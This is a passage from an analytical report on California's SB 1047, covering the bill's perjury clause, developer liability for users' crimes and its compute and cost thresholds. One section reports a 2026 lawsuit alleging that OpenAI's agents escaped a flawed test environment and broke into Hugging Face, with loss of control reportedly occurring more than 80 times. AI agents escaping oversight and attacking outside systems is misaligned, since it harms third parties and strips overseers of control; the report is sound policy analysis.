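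Wiener had a weaker case against a16z. He called its sentence misleading because it suggested that the bill covered startups, and because only people who intentionally lied to the government faced criminal liability. The sentence he quoted referred to "model developers" and did not mention startups, though the interview was plainly addressed to them. Lovely and another journalist, in *Lies and deception*, also accused a16z of leaving out the condition about lying. That criticism is fair to the sentence and to Midha's answer, but the introduction had mentioned misrepresentation.

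State documents confirm that the bill carried some criminal exposure. In its official digest of a spring version, the California Legislature said that the bill expanded "the scope of the crime of perjury". From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, quoted a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that the expansion might cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in incarceration. Critics could reasonably cite these documents against anyone who claimed that the bill had no criminal penalties. But the cost would have come from imprisoning people who lied, so the estimate doesn't support Y Combinator's claim that developers could be jailed for failing to anticipate misuse.

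Some opponents went much further. Brookings quotes a claim that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail developers for the "thoughtcrime" of AI research. The Division would have received the certificates and could have passed a suspicious one to a prosecutor, who would have had to prove to a jury that the officer who signed it had lied.

### Swearing to uncertain judgements

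The critics had a better argument, which Chris Lengerich, the founder of a startup called Context Fund, made two weeks before the Y Combinator letter appeared. He said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) that perjury makes sense for statements about the past. He asked how he could prove that his view of the future risks of a general-purpose technology would match the view of an unknown judge and jury ten years later, with no earlier cases to guide them.

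Lengerich was objecting to the certificate required before training, which the legislature soon removed, but his argument still applied to the forecasts in the annual certificate. Legally, a jury could disagree with his view of the risk and would only have to decide whether he had sincerely held it. But juries have to infer what someone believed from the evidence, and after a catastrophe a prosecutor would probably find an email in which an employee had warned of exactly that danger. An executive who had considered the warning and honestly disagreed might then look like a liar.

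It was also unclear what the bill required. *California’s proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed to the duty to adopt protections "appropriate in light of the risks" of a model. Leading researchers disagreed about which protections would be appropriate, yet an officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. An officer who honestly thought the protections were appropriate would not have committed perjury, but might understandably have hesitated to sign.

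Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the argument most fully in section B of its letter of 2 August. The firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but said the precise standard was willfulness, meaning a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the relevant facts. This correction makes little difference, because an officer who believes a statement does not know it to be false, whichever standard applies.

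The firm also argued that officers would have to decide which risks to include in the certificate and how to describe them, and might face criminal liability for leaving out some dire consequence "regardless of likelihood". But the certificate's wording covered only harms that a model "may reasonably cause or enable", so an officer who left out a far-fetched disaster would not have made a false statement. Still, the line between far-fetched and reasonable is unclear for a new technology, and a cautious lawyer would advise a client to stay well away from that line.

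According to a16z, lawyers would tell companies to list every risk they could think of, and the certificates would become less informative as they grew longer. The firm cited work by Joost Impink and colleagues on financial disclosures, which found that beyond a certain level, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. That finding concerns investors reading company accounts, and it may not apply to a state office reading reports from a handful of AI developers, whom the office could question directly. But the incentive a16z described is real, because companies will include a risk if omitting it might bring a criminal investigation and including it carries no penalty.

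The letter's argument from precedent was weaker. In it, a16z wrote that, to its knowledge, no government had ever made software developers certify the risks of their products under penalty of perjury, even before putting them on sale. The point about certifying before sale was out of date, because the certificates required before release had been removed along with the exemption in June, and the annual one applied only while a model was in commercial or public use. The general idea also has a precedent in American business. Since 2002, chief executives of listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, which are full of estimates, and they commit a federal crime if they knowingly certify a false one.

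The firm also complained that startups, unlike large companies, would have to pay expensive outside lawyers. A startup that could spend $100 million on computing for one model could probably afford a lawyer to review a yearly certificate. The cost would matter more if the bill's thresholds came to cover much smaller companies.

Brookings notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. It also mentions a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company. Ari Kagan, a consultant working with Wiener, had told a town hall in May that enforcement would be extremely light, since only the Attorney General could pursue penalties and had limited capacity. His assurance applied to civil penalties, but a county district attorney can also prosecute perjury.

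The Chamber of Progress warned that companies might be "investigated" for perjury after a user's misdeeds, which is a more realistic fear than prison. An investigation is expensive and embarrassing even if it comes to nothing. But the group then compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had used a Mustang. Perjury requires lying, so a closer comparison would be prosecuting a Ford executive for knowingly giving the government false test results about the Mustang.

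### What replaced the perjury clause

Wiener announced the removal of the clause on 15 August, less than two weeks after a16z's letter. Calvin summarised the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and wrote that the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability". The certificate became a "statement of compliance", which developers would send to the Attorney General.

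The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the penalty of perjury but still required the same senior officer to sign a statement addressing almost exactly the same points, including what harms the model might reasonably cause and how likely the protocol was to fail. The bill gave the Attorney General only civil remedies. It also prohibited developers from making false or materially misleading statements about their protocols in ways that broke other state laws.

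Calvin's word "new" mattered because the bill left other laws in force, including the law on submitting false documents to a public agency. An executive who deliberately deceived the Attorney General might still have faced a criminal charge under one of them. The amendment removed the critics' most alarming talking point, but Brookings doubted that it would change much in practice, because perjury seldom leads to a conviction.

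Many critics accepted that the amendments had improved the bill on criminal liability. In a coalition letter of 23 August, CCIA (2024), the computer and communications trade group, and its allies acknowledged that the amendments had addressed the perjury penalty, but still opposed the bill because of its civil liability. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* also conceded the improvement, but it described the old version as "arresting researchers for publishing open source models", which no version had provided for.

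NVCA (2024), the venture capital association, listed "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities" among the bill's penalties in a letter dated August. The letter also quotes the wording of the civil penalties from before that month's amendments, so NVCA may have written it before the text changed. The line was a reasonably accurate description of the July bill. The Midha interview was still on a16z's website in September 2026, with no note that the legislature had removed the clause.

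Wiener did not bring the clause back. SB 53, California's 2025 successor law, sets a civil penalty for noncompliance, which the state Attorney General enforces.

### How the claims hold up

Y Combinator's claim was false under every version of the bill, because failing to anticipate misuse was never perjury. Y Combinator could have learned this by looking up the definition of perjury. The claim was also much more frightening than the truth, because even founders who never lie to the state cannot foresee everything users will do.

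The interviewer's milder claim was true in June and July but stopped being true in August. It was easy to misunderstand because it left out the condition about lying, and Midha's answer encouraged the misunderstanding. a16z added to it in its August letter by quoting its own warning as one about "startups and their founders". The bill had no exemption for startups as such, but nobody at a startup had to sign a certificate unless the company trained or fine-tuned a model above the bill's thresholds.

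The argument about chilling effects was plausible, but nobody showed that a developer would have abandoned a model because of the certificate. a16z also exaggerated what an officer could be punished for leaving out. Still, asking executives to make uncertain forecasts under penalty of perjury was a real problem, and removing the penalty was a sensible response. A narrower response, based on Lengerich's distinction between the past and the future, would have kept the perjury penalty for facts, such as which tests a company had run and what they had found, and dropped it for predictions. Instead, the legislature dropped the penalty for both, so an executive who invented a test result would no longer have committed perjury.

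## Liability for harm done by a model's users

After the legislature removed the perjury clause, opponents of SB 1047 concentrated on the civil lawsuits, fines and court orders that a developer could face. Many of the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent would begin with someone misusing a model, such as a terrorist using one to design a weapon. Free-market critics asked why the company that built the model should be liable for that person's crime.

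### What could make a developer liable

Under the enrolled text, a developer was liable for a catastrophe only if the Attorney General showed that it had violated one of the bill's duties. Most of those duties concerned the risk of "critical harm", so the definition of that term largely determined what a developer had to guard against. The definition covered mass-casualty weapons and other harms of comparable gravity. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it, and a model's own conduct under limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Cyberattacks and a model's own conduct counted only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

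A covered model or one of its derivatives also had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, a phrase the bill did not define.

The bill had two exclusions besides the one for publicly available information. Harm caused by a model combined with other software did not count unless the model had materially contributed to what that software could do. The harm also had to result from the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide favourable to the bill, judges applying this last exclusion would often ask whether the criminal could have caused the harm anyway.

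Two duties mattered most for crimes committed by users. A developer had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place before releasing a model, and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. A court judging reasonable care would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol and several other factors, none of them conclusive.

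The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, those limits would be $100 million and $300 million. The Attorney General could also seek injunctions, compensation for losses, legal costs and punitive damages. California law reserves punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud, so an honest mistake would not lead to them.

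The bill voided any contract term that waived a developer's liability for violating it, or that shifted that liability to customers in exchange for access to a model. A court could also hold every company in an affiliated group responsible if the companies had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability, and this would stop the state from recovering what it was owed.

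### Should toolmakers answer for criminals?

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, made the simplest form of the objection in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California’s AI Leadership*, which says the bill "holds developers—not criminals—liable for misuse" and compares this liability to a tax on creating things. NetChoice also argued that more criminals would exploit AI, knowing they would not bear the consequences.

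That last claim is wrong. SB 1047 left every criminal law in force, so a hacker would have faced the same prison sentence with or without it. Andreessen Horowitz made the better argument that a further law aimed at AI would add little, because federal law already punishes people who build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. But the threat of prison does not deter a terrorist who expects to die, or a hacker whose government will never extradite him, which is the best reason to ask the developer to take precautions as well.

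As an example of existing law working, NetChoice cited a 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden's voice to voters in New Hampshire. The authorities found and prosecuted the person responsible. Prosecution after the event is a reasonable response to a fraudulent phone call, because the damage is limited and the culprit can be caught. But the case is little evidence that existing law is adequate for an attack that kills thousands of people.

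American law sometimes holds people who supply a dangerous thing responsible for what others do with it. Two decisions of the California Supreme Court show where the limits lie. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a car owner had left the key in the ignition, and a thief drove off and injured a motorcyclist. The court held that the owner was not liable. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, some young men who had been drinking started an unlocked bulldozer, could not stop it, and let it run into a house. The court held that the owners had a duty to take reasonable care to keep intruders from using the bulldozer, because it was so dangerous when out of control and it was easy to foresee that someone might meddle with it.

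The bulldozer case is a good guide to what the law might require of a developer whose model is stolen, but a less certain one when the developer has sold access to a customer who then commits a crime, because the bulldozer's owners never meant strangers to use it. The court's two questions, how dangerous the thing is and how foreseeable its misuse is, still make sense for AI. For a model that mostly writes essays and computer code, the answers would usually favour the developer, but not if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

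### The email to the water plant

Dean Ball's phishing example, which the Chamber of Progress quotes in full from his *Orange County Register* article, is a useful test of the enrolled text. In it, a skilled programmer who writes broken English wants to hack into a city's wastewater plant. He has a model such as ChatGPT write a professional email that appears to come from the plant's IT director, and he uses the email to steal passwords. He writes all the malicious code himself. Ball asked how the model or its developer could possibly know what the email was for.

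He was writing about an earlier version of the bill, which still required executives to make certifications under penalty of perjury. By August, the situation he described was much less of a threat to the developer.

A wastewater plant might well be critical infrastructure, since its failure could endanger public health, but an attack on one would count as a critical harm only if it caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Stolen passwords would fall far short of that, as would a sewage spill that cost $50 million to clean up.

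Even if the attack caused a deadly epidemic, it would count as a cyberattack under the bill only if the model had carried it out or given precise instructions for it. Here the model only wrote a message that a human then used. The Attorney General could argue instead that the epidemic falls under the bill's category of other grave harms, but a court might ask why the legislature mentioned precise instructions if any kind of help was enough.

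The email is also unlikely to have "materially enabled" the attack. The attacker needed help only with his English, and a friend or a much weaker model could have provided it. The exclusion for publicly available information fits imperfectly, because nobody had published this email, though any office worker could have written one like it. The exclusion for other software would help the developer more, if a court applied it to a model's output, because the email added nothing to what the malicious code could do.

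Even if the state won all these arguments, it would still have to show that the developer had violated a duty. A developer can take reasonable care without being able to recognise a criminal from an innocent-looking request. A court would also be unlikely to find that releasing a model was unreasonably risky just because the model could write business emails.

If the attacker had instead used an AI agent that researched the plant's staff, sent the emails, found a flaw in the control software and opened the valves, the model would have carried out the attack itself, which is what the bill was written to prevent. The difficult cases lie between these two. If the model had corrected the attacker's code as well as his English, lawyers could argue about whether its help was material and its instructions precise.

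In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball wrote that a critical harm includes giving precise instructions for a cyberattack on infrastructure, and that users can trick nearly all AI models into giving them. But giving instructions was never a critical harm unless mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage followed. Ball was right that the courts would have had to decide what "precise" meant.

### "Reasonable" without settled standards

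Many critics thought the bill was too vague for developers to know whether they were complying. The Chamber of Progress, writing while the perjury clause was still in the bill, quoted the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, on the bill's "chillingly vague enforcement regime". In its August letter, a16z complained that the July text gave almost no guidance on what "reasonable assurance" meant. The firm added that there were no standard ways to measure AI safety, so neither a developer nor its auditor would know what to aim for. Court decisions might eventually clarify the law, but until then the uncertainty would discourage developers.

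The legislature answered the first complaint by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that American courts have applied since the nineteenth century. The second was harder to answer because nobody knew how a court would apply that standard to AI. Drivers know roughly what careful driving involves because millions of people drive and judges have decided thousands of cases about accidents. In 2024, only a handful of companies were training models anywhere near the bill's threshold, and researchers disagreed about how to test them.

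*SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, an essay defending the bill, treats this flexibility as an advantage in a field without clear standards. The bill required developers to take the care expected of a normal organisation in their position, not to guarantee safety or take every conceivable precaution. The alternative was to write specific tests and safeguards into law, which would have been clearer but soon out of date. The free-market critics would have had good reason to object to those too.

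Ball also complained that the bill ignored trade-offs, since a safeguard that makes a model safer may make it less useful. The bill did not mention this problem, but the standard of reasonable care lets a court weigh a precaution's drawbacks against the danger it would reduce. A developer could argue that a safeguard would have ruined the product for very little gain in safety, though the argument might not succeed.

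### How close was this to strict liability?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Ball feared that SB 1047 would in practice impose strict liability. He had hoped the legislature would adopt a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, under which, as he read it, liability would have depended largely on the quality of a developer's safety plan. A developer whose plan was as good as its competitors' could have been fairly confident of avoiding liability. In the final text, the plan was only one of several factors.

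Under negligence law, a court can usually find a company liable even if it followed common industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI companies racing to release new models could be slow in the same way, and under Anthropic's proposal, as Ball understood it, each could have defended itself by showing that its precautions matched those of the others.

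Research on how people judge negligence gives some support to Ball's fear about juries. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those who had to decide in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. A majority of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking the precaution. A developer on trial after a catastrophe would face the same hindsight bias. But doctors and engineers face it too, and doctors still win most malpractice cases that go to trial, so hindsight makes negligence harsher than it should be without turning it into strict liability.

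The ban on unreasonably risky releases gave Ball's fear firmer support, although he did not rely on it. The ban did not mention reasonable care, and the factors for judging a developer's care did not expressly apply to it. If a developer tested a model thoroughly but missed a dangerous ability that no competent team would have found, it would have taken reasonable care, but the Attorney General could still have argued that the risk was unreasonable and the release illegal. A sensible judge would probably have asked what the developer could have known at the time. The *Section-By-Section Summary* points towards that reading, since it defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not accept. The legislature could have removed the doubt by limiting the ban to risks that the developer knew about or should have discovered.

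### Did the bill add to existing liability?

Wiener told Y Combinator and a16z that they were frightening founders with a risk that already existed. He wrote in July that anyone harmed could already sue a developer whose model contributed to the harm, however small the company. He called SB 1047's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than existing law because the bill covered only the most expensive models and only the Attorney General could enforce it.

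He was right about the general principle. Since 1872, California's Civil Code has made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, with no exception for software companies. But he overstated how certain existing liability was. A person injured by a model's user would have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty to protect strangers from such crimes, that it had been careless, and that its carelessness had caused the injury. As of 2024, no California court had settled how these rules applied to a large AI model.

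The comparison was also misleading because, under the text of SB 1047, the new duties would have applied in addition to the older law. A developer could have faced both a private lawsuit and a state fine over the same disaster. Victims might even have used a violation of SB 1047 to help prove negligence, because California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred.

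Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was narrower than Wiener suggested. Most people use software under a contract, and the economic loss rule generally bars them from suing for negligence over purely financial losses that the contract could have addressed. The firm cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), in which the California Supreme Court refused to let a homeowner sue a bank for negligence in handling his request to change his mortgage.

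This only partly answers Wiener. Under the rule, people can still sue over injuries or damaged property, and the victims of a biological weapon would not have signed a contract with the developer. The rule would therefore give developers little protection in the disasters that most worried the bill's supporters.

The rule matters more for cyberattacks. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied it to businesses that had no contract with the defendant. They had lost customers after a gas leak drove thousands of Los Angeles residents from their homes, and the court held that they could not sue the gas company for negligence over lost income alone. If hackers used a model to black out a region, much of the loss would also be income lost by shops and factories that had to close. SB 1047 did not limit "damage" to physical damage, and it let the Attorney General seek monetary damages. A court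 might therefore have made a developer pay for losses that ordinary negligence law leaves with the victims. On this point a16z was right that the bill could create new liability.

SB 1047 voided only waivers of liability for violating the bill itself. Ball wrote that broad liability waivers had been essential to the success of open-source software, which developers give away without any warranty. Under the bill, a developer could still disclaim responsibility for ordinary bugs, lost files or bad advice. The ban also had a precedent in California's Civil Code, which already voids contracts meant to exempt people from responsibility for their own violations of the law.

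### Could the state sue before a catastrophe?

In the same July letter, Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer had failed to test its model or reduce the risk, and "a catastrophe then occurs". He was describing the 20 June text, and his claim is not true of the bill that the legislature passed.

The bill allowed fines for violations that fell short of catastrophe. A violation had to cause death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or pose an imminent threat to public safety. An injury to one person therefore met the requirement, and so did an imminent threat, even if nobody was hurt.

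The enrolled text did not require harm for an injunction. It listed injunctions separately from fines and let the Attorney General seek them for any violation of the bill. If a company released a covered model without a safety protocol, the state could have gone to court the next day to make it write one or withdraw the model. The *Section-By-Section Summary* interprets the text the same way. It limits fines to violations that cause harm or pose an imminent danger, then says that courts can also order a developer to change or stop what it is doing.

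Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was right to warn Wiener that court orders against a developer could also affect startups, because a company that has built its product on someone else's model may suddenly lose access to that model. A judge would still have wanted a good reason to take a model away from its users, and might have preferred a milder order.

Wiener's description of the bill made it sound less threatening to founders but also less useful. SB 1047 was meant to make developers act before a disaster. If the state could sue only after thousands of deaths, the bill would have had much the same weakness as the after-the-fact lawsuits that Adam Thierer preferred.

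### What existing law can reach: California's suit against OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California had to rely on older laws. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

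According to the complaint, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, after deliberately removing safeguards included in its public products. The state also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

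The suit supports the free-market critics' view that existing law already applied to developers. Without SB 1047, California could still ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and give up any profits from the alleged violations. But critics who objected to the bill's vagueness and recommended existing law instead were accepting at least as much uncertainty, because a company that cannot tell what "reasonable care" requires will find it no easier to tell which business practices are "unfair".

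The older laws also don't suit such cases well. Much of the state's case is that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, and a developer that had promised nothing would be harder to sue on that ground. The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation, so it would need to prove 2,000 violations by both of them to collect $10 million, the most that SB 1047 allowed for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train. This is possible, since courts have sometimes counted every misleading advertisement as a separate violation, but the size of the fine would depend on how a judge counts violations.

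The larger difference is in what the state could find out before anything went wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the Attorney General's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. SB 1047 would have entitled the Attorney General to see the company's full safety protocol on request. SB 53, the successor law of 2025, did not fill this gap. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet that law's threshold for reporting, and Wiener called Newsom's choice of the narrower law over SB 1047 a mistake.

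California's suit is much weaker evidence about crimes committed by users. OpenAI's agents were taking part in its own tests, so nobody had misused a product the company sold. The word "negligence" isn't in the complaint's title either, and the case may end without a ruling on Wiener's claim that negligence law already covers developers.

In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska, filed separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares them to earlier claims against Meta. Most of the allegations concern harm to ChatGPT's own users, especially children, but Boone reports that the states also allege that the chatbot coached people to hurt or kill others. If a court holds OpenAI responsible for such an attack, it will have made a developer liable for a user's crime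 under laws that predate SB 1047.

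## The compute and cost thresholds

Most of the duties in SB 1047 fell on developers of covered models, so the bill's reach depended largely on which models it covered. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) warned that the bill's thresholds would soon cover many startups. The coalition of free-market groups made nearly the opposite complaint, arguing that as computing got cheaper, one company would face regulation for training a model that a rival could train without regulation six months later.

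### The two tests

Under SB 1047's enrolled text, a model was covered only if it met both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. Training had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. For a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, the fine-tuning had to use at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost, based on the average market price of cloud computing when training or fine-tuning began.

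Under the bill, the state could change the compute thresholds but could not lower the dollar thresholds without a new law. By the start of 2027, and every year after that, the Government Operations Agency had to issue updated compute thresholds for the Board of Frontier Models to approve. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figures stayed in force. The dollar thresholds rose with inflation from 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, mentions in *Guide to SB 1047* an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that the state could not lower the $100 million figure.

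The 5 June version of the bill added the $100 million condition and dropped an earlier test that covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this "The Big Flip" and thought it severely weakened the bill.

### What 10^26 operations cost

Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024. It would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which a company would divide among tens of thousands of chips. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the training costs about $139 million and the model is covered, but at $1.40 an hour it costs about $97 million and the model is not covered.

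| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Cost of 3×10^25 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | $42 million | 7.2×10^25 |
| $1.40 | $97 million | $29 million | 1.0×10^26 |
| $0.70 | $49 million | $15 million | 2.1×10^26 |
| $0.45 | $31 million | $9 million | 3.2×10^26 |

Newer chips do more work in an hour but also cost more to rent, so the relevant measure is the price per operation. Once that price falls below the equivalent of $1.44 an hour in this example, the cost threshold alone determines which models are covered. At the equivalent of 70 cents an hour, a company could train a model using twice the bill's compute threshold, and the bill still would not cover it.

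Mowshowitz concluded from this that the agency could use its power over the compute figures to exempt more models, but not to cover more. This is nearly right, but at $2 an hour, $100 million buys only 7.2×10^25 operations, so the agency could have covered models between that size and 10^26 by lowering the threshold. At prices below $1.44 an hour, lowering it would not have covered any more models.

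His forecast for fine-tuning looks much too optimistic. He assumed that 3×10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million by January 2027. For that to happen, the price of compute would have had to fall from $2 an hour by more than three quarters in under two and a half years.

### Would the thresholds reach more startups?

In a16z's June interview, Midha argued that better algorithms would soon let developers match a model trained with 10^26 operations while using far less computing. He was right about that, but wrong to conclude that the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". A model trained with less computing falls below the threshold, so better algorithms would lead it to cover fewer models. His argument would have worked against the performance test in the spring versions of the bill, but the legislature had removed that test two weeks before a16z published the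 interview.

His interviewer claimed that Apple's Macintosh G4, a desktop computer of the 1990s, was powerful enough to count as a national security threat under the bill. The interviewer confused a computer's speed with the total number of operations needed to train a model. A G4 performed roughly a billion operations a second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26.

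The Andreessen Horowitz letter of 2 August used a better comparison. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers" under limits so low that they would apply to today's smartphones. The example rightly shows that fixed technical limits go out of date. But those limits concerned speed, which improves until even affordable phones exceed them, while SB 1047 also set a $100 million cost minimum that no developer would pass by accident.

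The letter also said that early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, citing as evidence that many had raised more than that from investors. But a company also spends its investors' money on staff, experiments and running its products, and it may train several models. Even a leading developer's model could cost far less than $100 million to train at the time. Epoch AI, a research institute, quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train".

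Quoting the bill's fine-tuning clause, a16z said that at least three existing models already exceeded its threshold of 3×10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. But the clause counted only the computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, and developers had trained these three from scratch. All three were below 10^26 operations, so none would have been covered.

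However, a16z was right on two points about fine-tuning. Wiener had said that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, but the July text had no minimum cost for fine-tuning. At $2 an hour, about $42 million of fine-tuning could therefore create a new covered model. The July text also let the Frontier Model Division reset the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027. If it had chosen 10^24 operations, a startup that spent about $1.4 million on fine-tuning could have become subject to the bill.

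The firm went too far in saying that the bill put no "guardrails" on this power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had added some to the June text, requiring the thresholds to reflect scientific evidence and accepted standards and to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. These requirements would still have left officials much discretion. The $10 million minimum that the legislature added in August protected startups much more firmly. Calvin called it permanent because no agency could change it.

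So far, a16z's prediction that a large number of startups would soon be covered has not come true. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, but it estimated that only two of them exceeded 10^26. These were Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26. xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok-3, so it was a startup by age, but it had already raised billions of dollars.

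Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with plausible scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It concludes that regulators using a rule based only on compute would have to deal with a great many models or raise the threshold over time.

SB 1047's cost condition would have done some of this automatically, because many of those 200 models will probably cost less than $100 million to train. Cheaper computing would have made that threshold harder to reach, although the letter cited Moore's Law, the tendency of computer chips to improve rapidly, as evidence that startups would soon be covered. Startups would have crossed the threshold only by spending more. Some will spend more, since Epoch expects investment in the largest training runs to keep growing about threefold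 a year until 2030.

Engine (2024), a group that lobbies for startups, worried that regulators might raise or lower the threshold. Engine wrote that lowering it would subject more companies to regulation, but the $100 million minimum largely ruled that out. Engine also suggested that raising the threshold to keep up with technology might affect more companies, which makes little sense because a higher threshold covers fewer models.

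### Would a later rival escape?

The coalition's argument about a later rival, made in the letter on the R Street Institute's website, follows directly from the bill's text. If a company trains a model for $139 million and the price of computing then falls by 30 percent, a competitor can train an equally capable and equally dangerous model for $97 million. The first company must write a protocol, hire auditors and report incidents for as long as it offers its model, while the competitor has none of these duties.

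Whether this could happen within six months depends on how close the first model is to the threshold. A 5 percent fall in prices would be enough for a model that cost $105 million, but prices would have to fall by two thirds for one that cost $300 million, which would take much longer. The coalition's example was therefore most realistic for companies just above the threshold, which would also have had the strongest reason to delay training or make a model slightly smaller.

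The Assembly committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to change the cost threshold if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved capable of critical harm. Supporters accepted this weakness so they could promise small companies that cheaper computing would never bring them under the law.

The coalition also said that the cost of a training run is not always easy to state. Midha asked whether a developer might have to include data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs and payments to people who rate a model's answers, among other things. The bill already settled most of his questions because it counted only the cost of computing power, not data or salaries. For fine-tuning, it counted the cost of the fine-tuning but not that of the original model.

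The bill was less clear about whether abandoned runs and experiments counted toward the thresholds. A developer could argue that these runs had not trained the finished model, while the state could argue that they were part of the same project. "Average market price" also left room for disagreement, since cloud companies charge different prices for the same chip and Google trains its models mainly on chips of its own design. For a model just above 10^26 operations, choosing a chip price of $1.40 or $2 an hour would have decided whether the law applied, but a company planning to spend $500 million would have known that it was covered.

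### Who counted as a developer

Andreessen Horowitz's broadest claim concerned covered model derivatives. It pointed out that the July text set no minimum for modifications other than fine-tuning, and wrote that the law would, "practically speaking", apply to "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way".

This was wrong, because the bill gave its safety duties to developers, and modifying a model did not by itself make someone a developer. The June amendments defined a developer as a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, either from the beginning or by fine-tuning an existing model with "a sufficient quantity of computing power". If a startup connected a covered model to its customer database, the company that had trained the original model still held the duties relating to the resulting derivative.

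The meaning of "sufficient" may have been unclear in July, but the enrolled text defined it by reference to the compute and cost figures in the definition of a covered model. Calvin explained that a company had no obligations unless it did the full threshold amount of fine-tuning itself. If one startup spent $6 million fine-tuning an open-weight model and another spent $6 million improving the result, neither was a developer. He thought courts would recognize when companies had divided up the work to evade the law.

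The bill could have affected a startup indirectly, without regulating it, if the original developer restricted what customers could do with its model or decided not to publish the weights.

### A possible gap in the definition of "derivative"

The August amendments may have left some modified models outside the bill altogether. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the bill's definition of derivatives in July included copies of a covered model fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations. The enrolled text also required that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

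Read literally, the text treats a copy that someone fine-tunes for $10 million or less as neither a covered model nor a derivative. Such a copy is no longer unmodified, the clause on other modifications covers only those "unrelated to fine-tuning", and the clause on copies combined with other software would apply only if someone had also added software. This is only a reading of the text, which no court ever had to interpret.

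The gap could have been serious, because people can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for far less than $10 million. If a terrorist did this and used the modified model to design a weapon, the original developer could argue that a model the law didn't cover had caused the harm.

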